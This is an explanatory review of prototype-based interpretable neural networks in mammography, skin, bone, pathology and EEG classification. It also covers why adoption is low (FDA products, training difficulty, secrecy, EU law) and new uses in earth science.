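When researchers at Duke University first trained ProtoPNet on breast masses, it scored well on validation images but relied on medically irrelevant parts of the mammogram. In response, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, including Chen and Rudin, changed the design in *IAIA-BL* (2021) so that a radiologist's markings guide training.

### Breast masses

IAIA-BL assesses a mass that a radiologist has already found. Its prototypes classify the margin, or edge, of the mass as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards). A second step predicts cancer from the three margin scores $c$, $i$ and $s$ alone:

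$$\log\frac{P(\text{malignant})}{1-P(\text{malignant})}=\frac{-16c-10i+6s-155}{100}.$$

A doctor can check by hand the second step, which converts margin scores into the odds of cancer. Adding ten points to the score for a spiculated margin multiplies the odds by about 1.8, and adding ten to the score for a circumscribed margin divides them by about 5. Barnett and colleagues trained this step separately so that the malignancy labels couldn't alter the margin scores.

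They also changed how ProtoPNet finds and scores its matches. Each similarity score is the average of the nine best matches in a 14-by-14 grid, whereas ProtoPNet uses only the best one. A radiologist marked the parts of the margin that reveal its type on 30 images, and training penalises prototype matches anywhere else in those images. On the other images, training penalises only matches outside the lesion.

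The team had 1,136 images from 484 Duke patients but left out more than half of the images because the margin was hidden or of a rare type. The 78 test images also came from Duke. The main measure was AUROC (also called AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Ordinary VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
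| Margin type (AUROC) | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Malignancy (AUROC) | 0.84 | – | 0.87 |
| Highlighted area that is on the lesion (%) | 94 | 51 | 45 to 53 |
| Highlighted area that is on the marked margin (%) | 41 | 24 | 21 to 24 |

All three networks have the same backbone, but the comparison slightly favours VGG-16 because the team chose that model's best training epoch by test accuracy. IAIA-BL matches VGG-16 on margins and scores 0.03 lower on malignancy, a plausible gap for a model that predicts malignancy only from a mass's margin. But the 95% confidence interval for IAIA-BL's malignancy score runs from 0.74 to 0.94, so 75 test cases are too few to show whether the two models are equal. Duke radiologists scored 0.91 on the same cases, with more information than the model but on ordinary computer monitors.

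IAIA-BL's margin classifications also matched the labelling radiologist's more closely than radiologists' classifications had matched each other's in earlier studies. This result is less impressive because the network was trained on that same radiologist's labels.

The highlighting results show that the penalty worked, although more than half of the highlighted area is still off the marked margin.

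Even an accurate malignancy score might not change what doctors do. As Barnett and colleagues point out, doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of cancer, so a patient with a 5% risk and one with a 95% risk both get one. To spare patients a biopsy, a model would have to identify masses with a risk below 2%. Even if none of the masses it cleared turned out to be cancer, it would take about 150 of them to show with 95% confidence that their risk was below 2%, twice as many as in the whole test set.

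### Predicting breast cancer years ahead

Mirai is a black-box model that predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a screening mammogram. Its developers trained it on images from 56,786 patients and tested it at seven hospitals on three continents. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) asked how much of its accuracy comes from differences between the left and right breast.

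Researchers replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other, which removed every difference between the two sides. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even for women with visible lesions that needed attention.

AsymMirai keeps the convolutional network that Mirai uses to extract features and drops the transformer that turns them into a prediction. In its place are four simple steps:

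1. Compare the features of the left and right breast at corresponding places.
2. Find the window where they differ most, which covers 1/25 of the image.
3. Do this for both standard views, one from above and one from the side at an angle.
4. Average the two differences to get the risk score.

The window on the mammogram shows which region the score came from, but the features computed from that region are as hard to interpret as those of any other backbone.

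Donnelly and colleagues compared the models on screening mammograms from Emory University. Longer forecasts covered fewer patients because fewer had enough follow-up.

| Forecast | Patients | AsymMirai (AUC) | Mirai (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The AsymMirai paper describes the performance of AsymMirai and Mirai as similar and notes that their confidence intervals overlap. But both models scored the same patients, and tests designed for such paired comparisons found a significant difference at every forecast length. AsymMirai also had an advantage because it was trained on other patients from the Emory dataset, while Mirai was trained on data from elsewhere. The two models' scores have a correlation of about 0.7, so asymmetry accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's predictions.

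The display did help the researchers understand some errors. In one false alarm, the window showed that the patient's breast had been badly positioned for one image. In another, an implant was visible in only one of the two matching views. Mirai had also given the badly positioned patient a high score, but without any indication of why.

Both models were less accurate for African American women than for white women. For three-year forecasts, AsymMirai scored 0.63 for African American women and 0.73 for white women, while Mirai scored 0.69 and 0.77. Donnelly and colleagues attribute AsymMirai's gap to the feature extractor it takes from Mirai, whose training data included few African American patients, and making the last stage interpretable did not correct it.

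The article reports a three-year AUC of 0.92 for 183 patients whose window stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next. These patients came from a group of 549, of whom only five developed cancer, so the figure depends on at most five cancer cases. The group's cancer rate was 0.9%, compared with 2.6% in the whole dataset, because a stable window usually meant that nothing in the breast had changed.

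*VMRA-MaR* (2025) nevertheless builds on this idea. It tracks the point of greatest asymmetry over several screenings and gives a region more weight if the point barely moves, treating this as a sign of a persistent abnormality. That could be right for women whose asymmetry is large, but the Emory data suggest that a stable location is more often reassuring.

Other designs try to recover lost accuracy by learning from a black box. *Mammo-FM* (2025) puts AsymMirai's comparison on top of a larger pretrained network and trains the combined model partly to imitate Mirai's predictions. BRAIxProtoPNet++, one of the models that *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) compares, trains a ProtoPNet to imitate an ordinary network that processes the whole image. If this works, a hospital could use an interpretable model without giving up much accuracy, but someone would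 still have to build the black box first.

### Shortcuts in skin and bone images

PIP-Net, which learns its prototypes before it is given any class labels, has been tested on a broader range of medical images. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta and colleagues trained it on two public collections, one of skin lesions and one of bone X-rays, and on hip and ankle X-rays from a Dutch hospital group. They tested each network on held-out images from the same source.

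| | Test images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 3,097 | 94.1 |
| Bone X-rays | 3,197 | 82.1 |
| Hip X-rays | 1,864 | 94.0 |
| Ankle X-rays | 5,202 | 77.3 |

Only the skin result is compared with a black box. Accuracy is a poor measure here because 88% of the skin images are benign, so a program that called every image benign would be 88% accurate. PIP-Net recognised 97.7% of the benign lesions but only 67.0% of the malignant ones. Nauta and colleagues consider this comparable to an earlier black box, which they report recognised 90% of benign lesions and 75% of malignant ones. On the 361 malignant test images, that difference amounts to about 29 more missed cancers for PIP-Net. A different decision threshold might remove the difference, but it would produce more false alarms.

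About half of the benign skin images show a coloured calibration sticker and none of the malignant ones do, which is a known bias in the dataset. PIP-Net had learned 43 prototypes that matched stickers. When the researchers pasted stickers onto the malignant images, the share that the network recognised as malignant fell from 67.0% to 9.1%. Deleting the sticker prototypes restored it to 65.7% and lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set by only 0.6 points.

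This deletion worked better than most of those in the correction experiments, probably because PIP-Net had also learned useful prototypes for the lesions. But the researchers knew about the stickers in advance and used existing outlines of them to find the prototypes to delete.

The hip X-rays are a better test of whether prototypes can reveal something new. The team looked through the prototypes and found that 20 of the 42 that counted towards a fracture responded only to one view. Hospital staff take this view in the emergency room when a patient can't move, and patients who can't move often have a broken hip. The network was therefore partly detecting how staff had taken the picture, much like the chest X-ray network that relied on the word "portable".

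Deleting these prototypes worked less well than deleting those for the stickers. For about half of the images with the emergency view, the network then had no evidence for any class and scored them all zero. PIP-Net can withhold a prediction in such cases, which is safer than guessing, but the patients in these images are the most likely to have a fracture. The network would need retraining to be useful for them.

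The prototypes also exposed faults in the data. One matched plaster casts, which revealed follow-up X-rays that should not have been in the ankle collection. Another matched metal implants and revealed an X-ray wrongly labelled normal.

A trauma surgeon helped the team compare the prototypes with medical knowledge. The most common ankle prototype corresponded to a recognised type of fracture, although the training labels said only whether there was a fracture. The leading hip prototype was harder to interpret. It matched the hip joint, although the break was often slightly lower, and the researchers suggest that it may respond to signs of arthritis or ageing bone. Either would be a real risk factor, but a doctor might think the box marked the fracture.

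Geerdink (2025), one of the researchers, later presented an interface that would let doctors use the hip network, but noted that its practical effectiveness and fit with medical workflows were still unexplored.

### Tissue slides

A scanned tissue slide can contain billions of pixels and usually has a single label, such as "tumour". Rymarczyk, Pardyl and colleagues (2021), in *ProtoMIL*, cut each slide into small patches and compare every patch with the prototypes in the same way as ProtoPNet. If $h_i$ is the list of similarities for patch $i$, the slide's similarities are a weighted average,

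$$h=\sum_i a_i h_i ,$$

where the attention weights $a_i$ add up to one. The last layer classifies the slide from $h$.

ProtoMIL also uses the attention weights in training. The 399 breast cancer slides in Camelyon16 have nearly 9,000 patches each on average, and fewer than 10% of the patches contain tumour, so ordinary training might produce only prototypes of healthy tissue. ProtoMIL multiplies the cluster and separation costs by the attention weights, which gives patches with higher weights more influence on the prototypes.

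Earlier attention models could show a pathologist which patches mattered. ProtoMIL also shows which training examples those patches resemble. But a learned function sets the attention weights, and the prototypes don't explain why one patch has a higher weight than another.

The accuracy results are mixed. On 58 breast tissue images, ProtoMIL was 76.7% accurate, compared with 75.1% for the best black box, a gap well within the margin of error. On 100 colon images it was clearly worse, at 81.3% compared with 90.8%, which Rymarczyk and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Its AUC on Camelyon16 was slightly higher than that of the other models, but it scored slightly lower than a transformer called TransMIL on larger sets of lung and kidney slides.

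The test slides all came from the same collections as the training slides. The scores for the competing models came from earlier papers, so differences in pretraining could explain some of the gaps, whichever model scored higher.

### Clinicians reading brain recordings

The most direct evidence about clinicians comes from electroencephalography (EEG) recordings rather than photographs. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and hospitals use it to watch for seizures in critically ill patients. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype network that sorts 50-second recordings into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". Each prototype is an entire recording rather than part of one.

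The study used 50,697 recordings from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, about half for training and half for testing. Experts often disagree about how to classify these recordings, so the study treated the label that most raters chose as correct. The interpretable network had a higher AUROC than SPaRCNet, the leading black box for the task, on five of the six classes, with gains of 0.01 to 0.03, and the same AUROC on the sixth. However, its feature extractor started from SPaRCNet's trained weights. Some of the gain may come from the additional training, and the result doesn't show that the interpretable network could have done as well without the black box.

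The team also tested its network on 1,500 recordings from 327 patients at a second hospital, Brigham and Women's. The average AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.85. The mix of patterns was very different there, with 60% of recordings in the "other" class compared with 22% at the first hospital. The article gives no score for SPaRCNet on these recordings, so it is unclear whether a black box's AUROC would have fallen further or not as far.

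Eight people completed the reader study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors. None were EEG specialists. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with help from the network and once without. Half of the original group had help first and the other half had it second, so that practice wouldn't favour either condition. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and all eight people improved.

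This is a large gain, and the crossover design makes practice an unlikely explanation. But participants saw both a similar prototype recording and a bar chart of the network's predicted probabilities. Someone who ignored the prototype and chose the class with the highest probability would probably have improved too. The study had no condition with the bar chart alone, so its results can't separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the prediction.

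TechTarget reported that the group also did better than people who had used a black-box model in an earlier study. Different people took part in that study, so the comparison is weak.

The choice of recordings may also have made the help look better than it would be in a hospital. The team selected recordings on which the experts largely agreed and included equal numbers of each pattern. Real patients produce many ambiguous recordings, and a nurse or junior doctor would most want advice on those.

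### Parity and better decisions

If each dataset counts separately, the interpretable model was at least as accurate as the black box in about half of these comparisons. The designers of the interpretable model ran nearly all of them. Including other results would raise the count. For example, the review *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) mentions XProtoNet, a prototype network with state-of-the-art results for 14 diseases on public chest X-rays.

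A count also gives too much weight to small studies. With 78 mammograms or 58 tissue images, a loss of several points would be hard to detect, so the lack of a clear difference is weak evidence of parity. In the two largest comparisons, which could detect small differences, AsymMirai lost up to 0.05 and the EEG network gained up to 0.03. AsymMirai reduces its evidence to a single measure of asymmetry, whereas the EEG network can learn whatever features are useful and is constrained only in how it compares them. Designs that place tighter limits on what the model can use seem likely to lose more accuracy.

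Only the EEG study tested its interpretable model on patients from another hospital. The other studies therefore don't show whether the constraint helps a model avoid local shortcuts, which is one of the main reasons to want it in medicine.

The EEG study is also the only one of these that measured how clinicians perform with a model's help. People without specialist training labeled recordings more accurately with an interpretable system than with no system. Ordinary networks can have a similar effect. Nauta and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists became better at detecting hip fractures when they saw such a network's predictions.

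None of these studies compared clinicians who saw only the prediction with clinicians who also saw prototypes, so none shows that prototypes improve decisions. The average accuracy in the EEG study doesn't measure how often participants accepted the network's mistakes, as lay workers often did in Kim and colleagues' bird experiments. Participants in the EEG study also labeled patterns without choosing treatments, although doctors rely partly on these patterns to choose between mild and aggressive seizure drugs.

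## How much prototype networks are used, and why not more

In 2024, Willard and colleagues asked why people don't use prototype networks if they are effective and interpretable. In their experience, practitioners facing a new problem usually choose an ordinary deep network. Willard and colleagues gave no figures, but they helped develop prototype networks, so they had no reason to understate the networks' success. The available counts, nearly all from medicine, support their observation.

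### Medical products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the medical devices it clears for sale. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) read the summaries for 104 AI products that help clinicians interpret images, all cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Most displayed no explanation. The rest usually showed the location of a finding with a box or heat map. Five products described a finding in words, such as "round", five gave measurements, and one showed similar example cases.

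That last product may or may not contain a prototype network. McNamara and colleagues sorted products by what the clinician sees, and an ordinary network can also retrieve similar cases from its training data. A company could also use a prototype network but display only its predictions, and the product would then count as having no explanation.

The number of devices has also grown. Youn counted 1,430 AI devices of all kinds in the FDA's registry in March 2026. But the registry is a poor way to find prototype networks. According to the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the agency is still developing ways to identify devices that contain large language models, and it encourages manufacturers to include the relevant information in their public summaries. Prototype networks are less well known and would be even easier to miss, so some hospitals may be using them without any public record.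 The FDA's records also leave out products sold only in other countries and uses outside medicine, such as inspecting factory parts.

### Research on medical images

Research papers describe their methods in more detail than product summaries do. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 371 studies from 2017 to 2024. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers only studies in which clinicians had evaluated the explanations. A third review, *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, covers photographs of the mouth.

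| Review | Studies | Most common approach | Prototypes and related designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 | Post-hoc explanation only: 305 | Concept, prototype or causal designs: 7 |
| Ud Din and colleagues | 51 | GradCAM heat maps: 20 | ProtoPNet: 2 |
| *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* | 127 | GradCAM heat maps: 31 | Case-based reasoning: 2 |

Fotopoulos and colleagues excluded tissue slides and close-up skin images, two areas where researchers have tested prototype networks, so their count is probably a little low. Even so, all three reviews found that prototypes are rare.

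Only 45 of the 371 cancer studies reported connecting their model to a system that supports clinical decisions, and few of those models reached clinical use. These figures cover explainable models of every kind, and prototype networks are rare among them.

*Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports a steady rise in papers on models with built-in explanations, nearly half of them about medical images. These figures come from Google Scholar keyword searches, so they measure how much researchers write about such models, not whether anyone uses them.

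### Shared software

Until recently, a developer who wanted to try several prototype designs had to work with separate code for each. In *CaBRNet, an open-source library for developing and evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models*, researchers at the French institute CEA List describe a common framework for them. They warn that updates to machine learning software can stop older code from running unless it is changed. The May 2024 version supported only ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with four more designs planned. The researchers had released six trained networks, all ProtoTrees for identifying birds. They hoped to attract companies as well as researchers, but didn't name any company using the library.

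In their ProtoPNeXt framework, Willard and colleagues removed another practical obstacle by rewriting the deformable prototypes so that users no longer had to compile special code for the graphics processor.

There are other signs of commercial interest. For example, two of the four researchers behind OPAL also list a company in Valencia as an affiliation, though this doesn't show that any customer uses the network.

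### Difficult training

Willard and colleagues argue that prototype networks aren't used more because nobody understood which choices made them accurate, so developers had trouble getting good results on new data. Their tuning experiments support the first claim, but the second is a reasonable guess, since the team didn't ask practitioners why they had chosen other networks.

Interpretable designs are usually more complicated to train than ordinary networks. Carretero and colleagues compared eight earlier interpretable designs. Seven needed more than one stage of training and seven needed extra penalties in the training objective, while an ordinary network needs neither. As recently as 2025, *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* used an automated search to find training settings for each of the ProtoPNets it started from.

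A company could easily afford the computing time. With cosine similarity, Willard and colleagues' search stopped finding much improvement after less than 100 hours of graphics-processor time on every backbone, or about a day on their four processors. Expertise may be harder to find. Rudin wrote in 2019 that researchers learn deep learning but not interpretable machine learning, that standard toolkits offer little support for it, and that many organisations have no analysts who can build such models.

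A developer can avoid all of this by adding a heat map to a finished network, which requires no retraining. This is probably a large part of why GradCAM is so much more common than ProtoPNet. If difficult training was the main obstacle, designs like OPAL, which is simpler to train, should spread where earlier ones did not, but OPAL was only presented in August 2026, so it is too early to tell.

### Little for a buyer to gain

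Prototype networks are rarely more accurate than well-trained ordinary networks. Even if they were easier to train, a hospital or company would have a reason to switch only if it wanted their explanations.

Many products have no place to show a prototype network's explanations. Of the 104 products that McNamara and colleagues found, 59% were for triage. Triage products flag suspicious scans so that a clinician looks at them sooner, but they don't mark the location of the finding. The main study the FDA requires for such a product tests how accurate the AI is on its own. A prototype network could help the manufacturer find faults during development, but the customer would still see only a flag.

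When clinicians do see explanations, the benefits are uncertain. In one experiment that Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The additional gain with the heat map was not statistically significant. In another, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with GradCAM maps during real work and did not change their diagnoses.

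Those experiments used heat maps, and prototypes might do better. Ud Din and colleagues report that example-based explanations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9% in one study. But in one of the two ProtoPNet studies in their review, the explanations made clinicians more accurate when the network was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and raised their confidence in both cases. Kim and colleagues found the same problem with lay workers and birds.

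Doubts about whether prototypes are faithful or useful could also put buyers off, but researchers have similar doubts about heat maps, so this can't explain why heat maps are more popular. In one study in Ud Din and colleagues' review, radiologists found heat maps of prostate scans hard to interpret and trusted the system less after seeing them. Nearly half of the cancer studies that Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed reported no validation of their explanations. Developers who don't check explanations have little reason to choose the more faithful kind, especially if it takes more work.

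### The move to large pretrained models

Another possible reason prototype networks aren't used more is that developers now start from large pretrained networks that they lack the resources to retrain, or use general-purpose models that handle both text and images. Most prototype networks were designed for smaller backbones that developers could adjust during training.

The move to large models probably doesn't explain the low use so far, because prototype networks were already rare among the products cleared by October 2023 and the studies published by 2024. Convolutional networks, the kind ProtoPNet was built for, still made up 57% of the deep learning models in the cancer studies. The move could well limit use in future, although prototype methods for frozen networks partly solve this problem. They don't help developers who can reach a model only through a company's online service, because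 prototypes require access to the features inside the network.

### The value of secrecy

Rudin's main explanation is commercial. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could use a simple model for free. COMPAS is her central example, since anyone can copy the three rules that match it. A wrong prediction also harms the prisoner or patient rather than the company. Rudin suggests that funders could instead pay developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and release it to the public.

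This argument is weaker for images. Nobody can copy a ProtoPNet from its score sheet, because the company can show customers the prototypes while keeping the backbone's millions of weights secret. So a prototype network can be interpretable in Rudin's sense and still be a trade secret. The prototypes do reveal pieces of the training images, which might worry a company whose images came from patients or from a competitor's market.

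Secrecy also can't explain why academics with no product to protect chose post-hoc explanations just as heavily. Only 21 of the 371 cancer studies relied on intrinsically interpretable models alone. Secrecy may still matter for products, but researchers are more likely put off by the extra work of training.

### Laws that require an explanation

European law gives companies little reason to choose an interpretable model over a black box with an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A doctor who reads a scan with a classifier's help normally makes the decision, so Article 22 would not usually apply, though the EU's highest court has interpreted it rather widely, according to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research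 programme on algorithms and society. Other articles of the GDPR entitle people to information about automated decisions, but legal scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

The EU's AI Act goes further and treats AI in medical products for cancer diagnosis as high-risk. According to Fotopoulos and colleagues, its transparency rules require that the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, can interpret the output and use it appropriately, with clear instructions and human oversight. Interpreting an output is a lower standard than understanding how the model produced it. A manual that explains what a risk score means and how often it is wrong might be enough, even if nobody knows how the network calculates the score.

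Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision (RGPD, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). A bank could meet the first requirement by describing how its staff use a credit score. The article does not require the bank to explain how the score is calculated.

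The right also covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring. It excludes a diagnostic system that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, so a patient might have no right under Article 86 to an explanation from the hospital whose software read their scan. According to the AlgoSoc piece, Article 86 has limited practical value anyway because it overlaps with the GDPR.

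Most of the high-risk rules are not yet in force. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* (2026) says the date for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028. These dates apply to duties in Chapter III of the Act. The right to an explanation is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, so it is less clear when people will be able to use it.

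The law therefore helps explain why companies feel no pressure to adopt prototype networks, but it is unlikely to be what stops them from doing so. These articles contain no equivalent of either mandate that Rudin proposed. Even after 2028, a company might satisfy the articles with an ordinary network and a heat map.

Standards for testing explanations could make more difference. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by FDA staff, proposes four criteria: whether similar images get similar explanations, whether the explanation is close to the truth, whether it matches the model's internal workings, and whether it improves performance on the task. ProtoPNet should do well on the third criterion because of its score sheet, but its unstable matches could count against it on the first. The criteria are a research proposal, and manufacturers don't have to follow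 them.

### New uses in earth science

Prototype networks may be better suited to climate and satellite data than to many medical products. Scientists working with these data want to know whether a network's reasons agree with the physics, and post-hoc methods have given them conflicting explanations of the same climate prediction. The existing designs were built and tested on ordinary photographs, so they need some changes first.

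ProtoPNet ignores where in a picture a match occurs, but on a map the location often matters. A 2022 climate network by Barnes and colleagues therefore multiplies each similarity by a learned weight for its position on the grid. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2026) adds separate prototypes for each kind of measurement. The red, green and blue values in a photograph together describe one colour, but in climate data one layer might be wind and another temperature, and a user may want to know which of them influenced the prediction.

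Their network compares each layer with its own prototypes, which can come from different training examples, and combines the similarities in a weighted sum. They used it to identify phases of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a large weather pattern in the tropics, and to classify land use from satellite images. They report that it performed comparably to standard networks. They also examined whether prototypes can explain an already trained black-box network, which would spare scientists from training a new one.

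These are new research applications, and nobody has measured whether use in the field is growing. Narayanan and Bergen describe prototype methods as relatively underused in climate and earth science.
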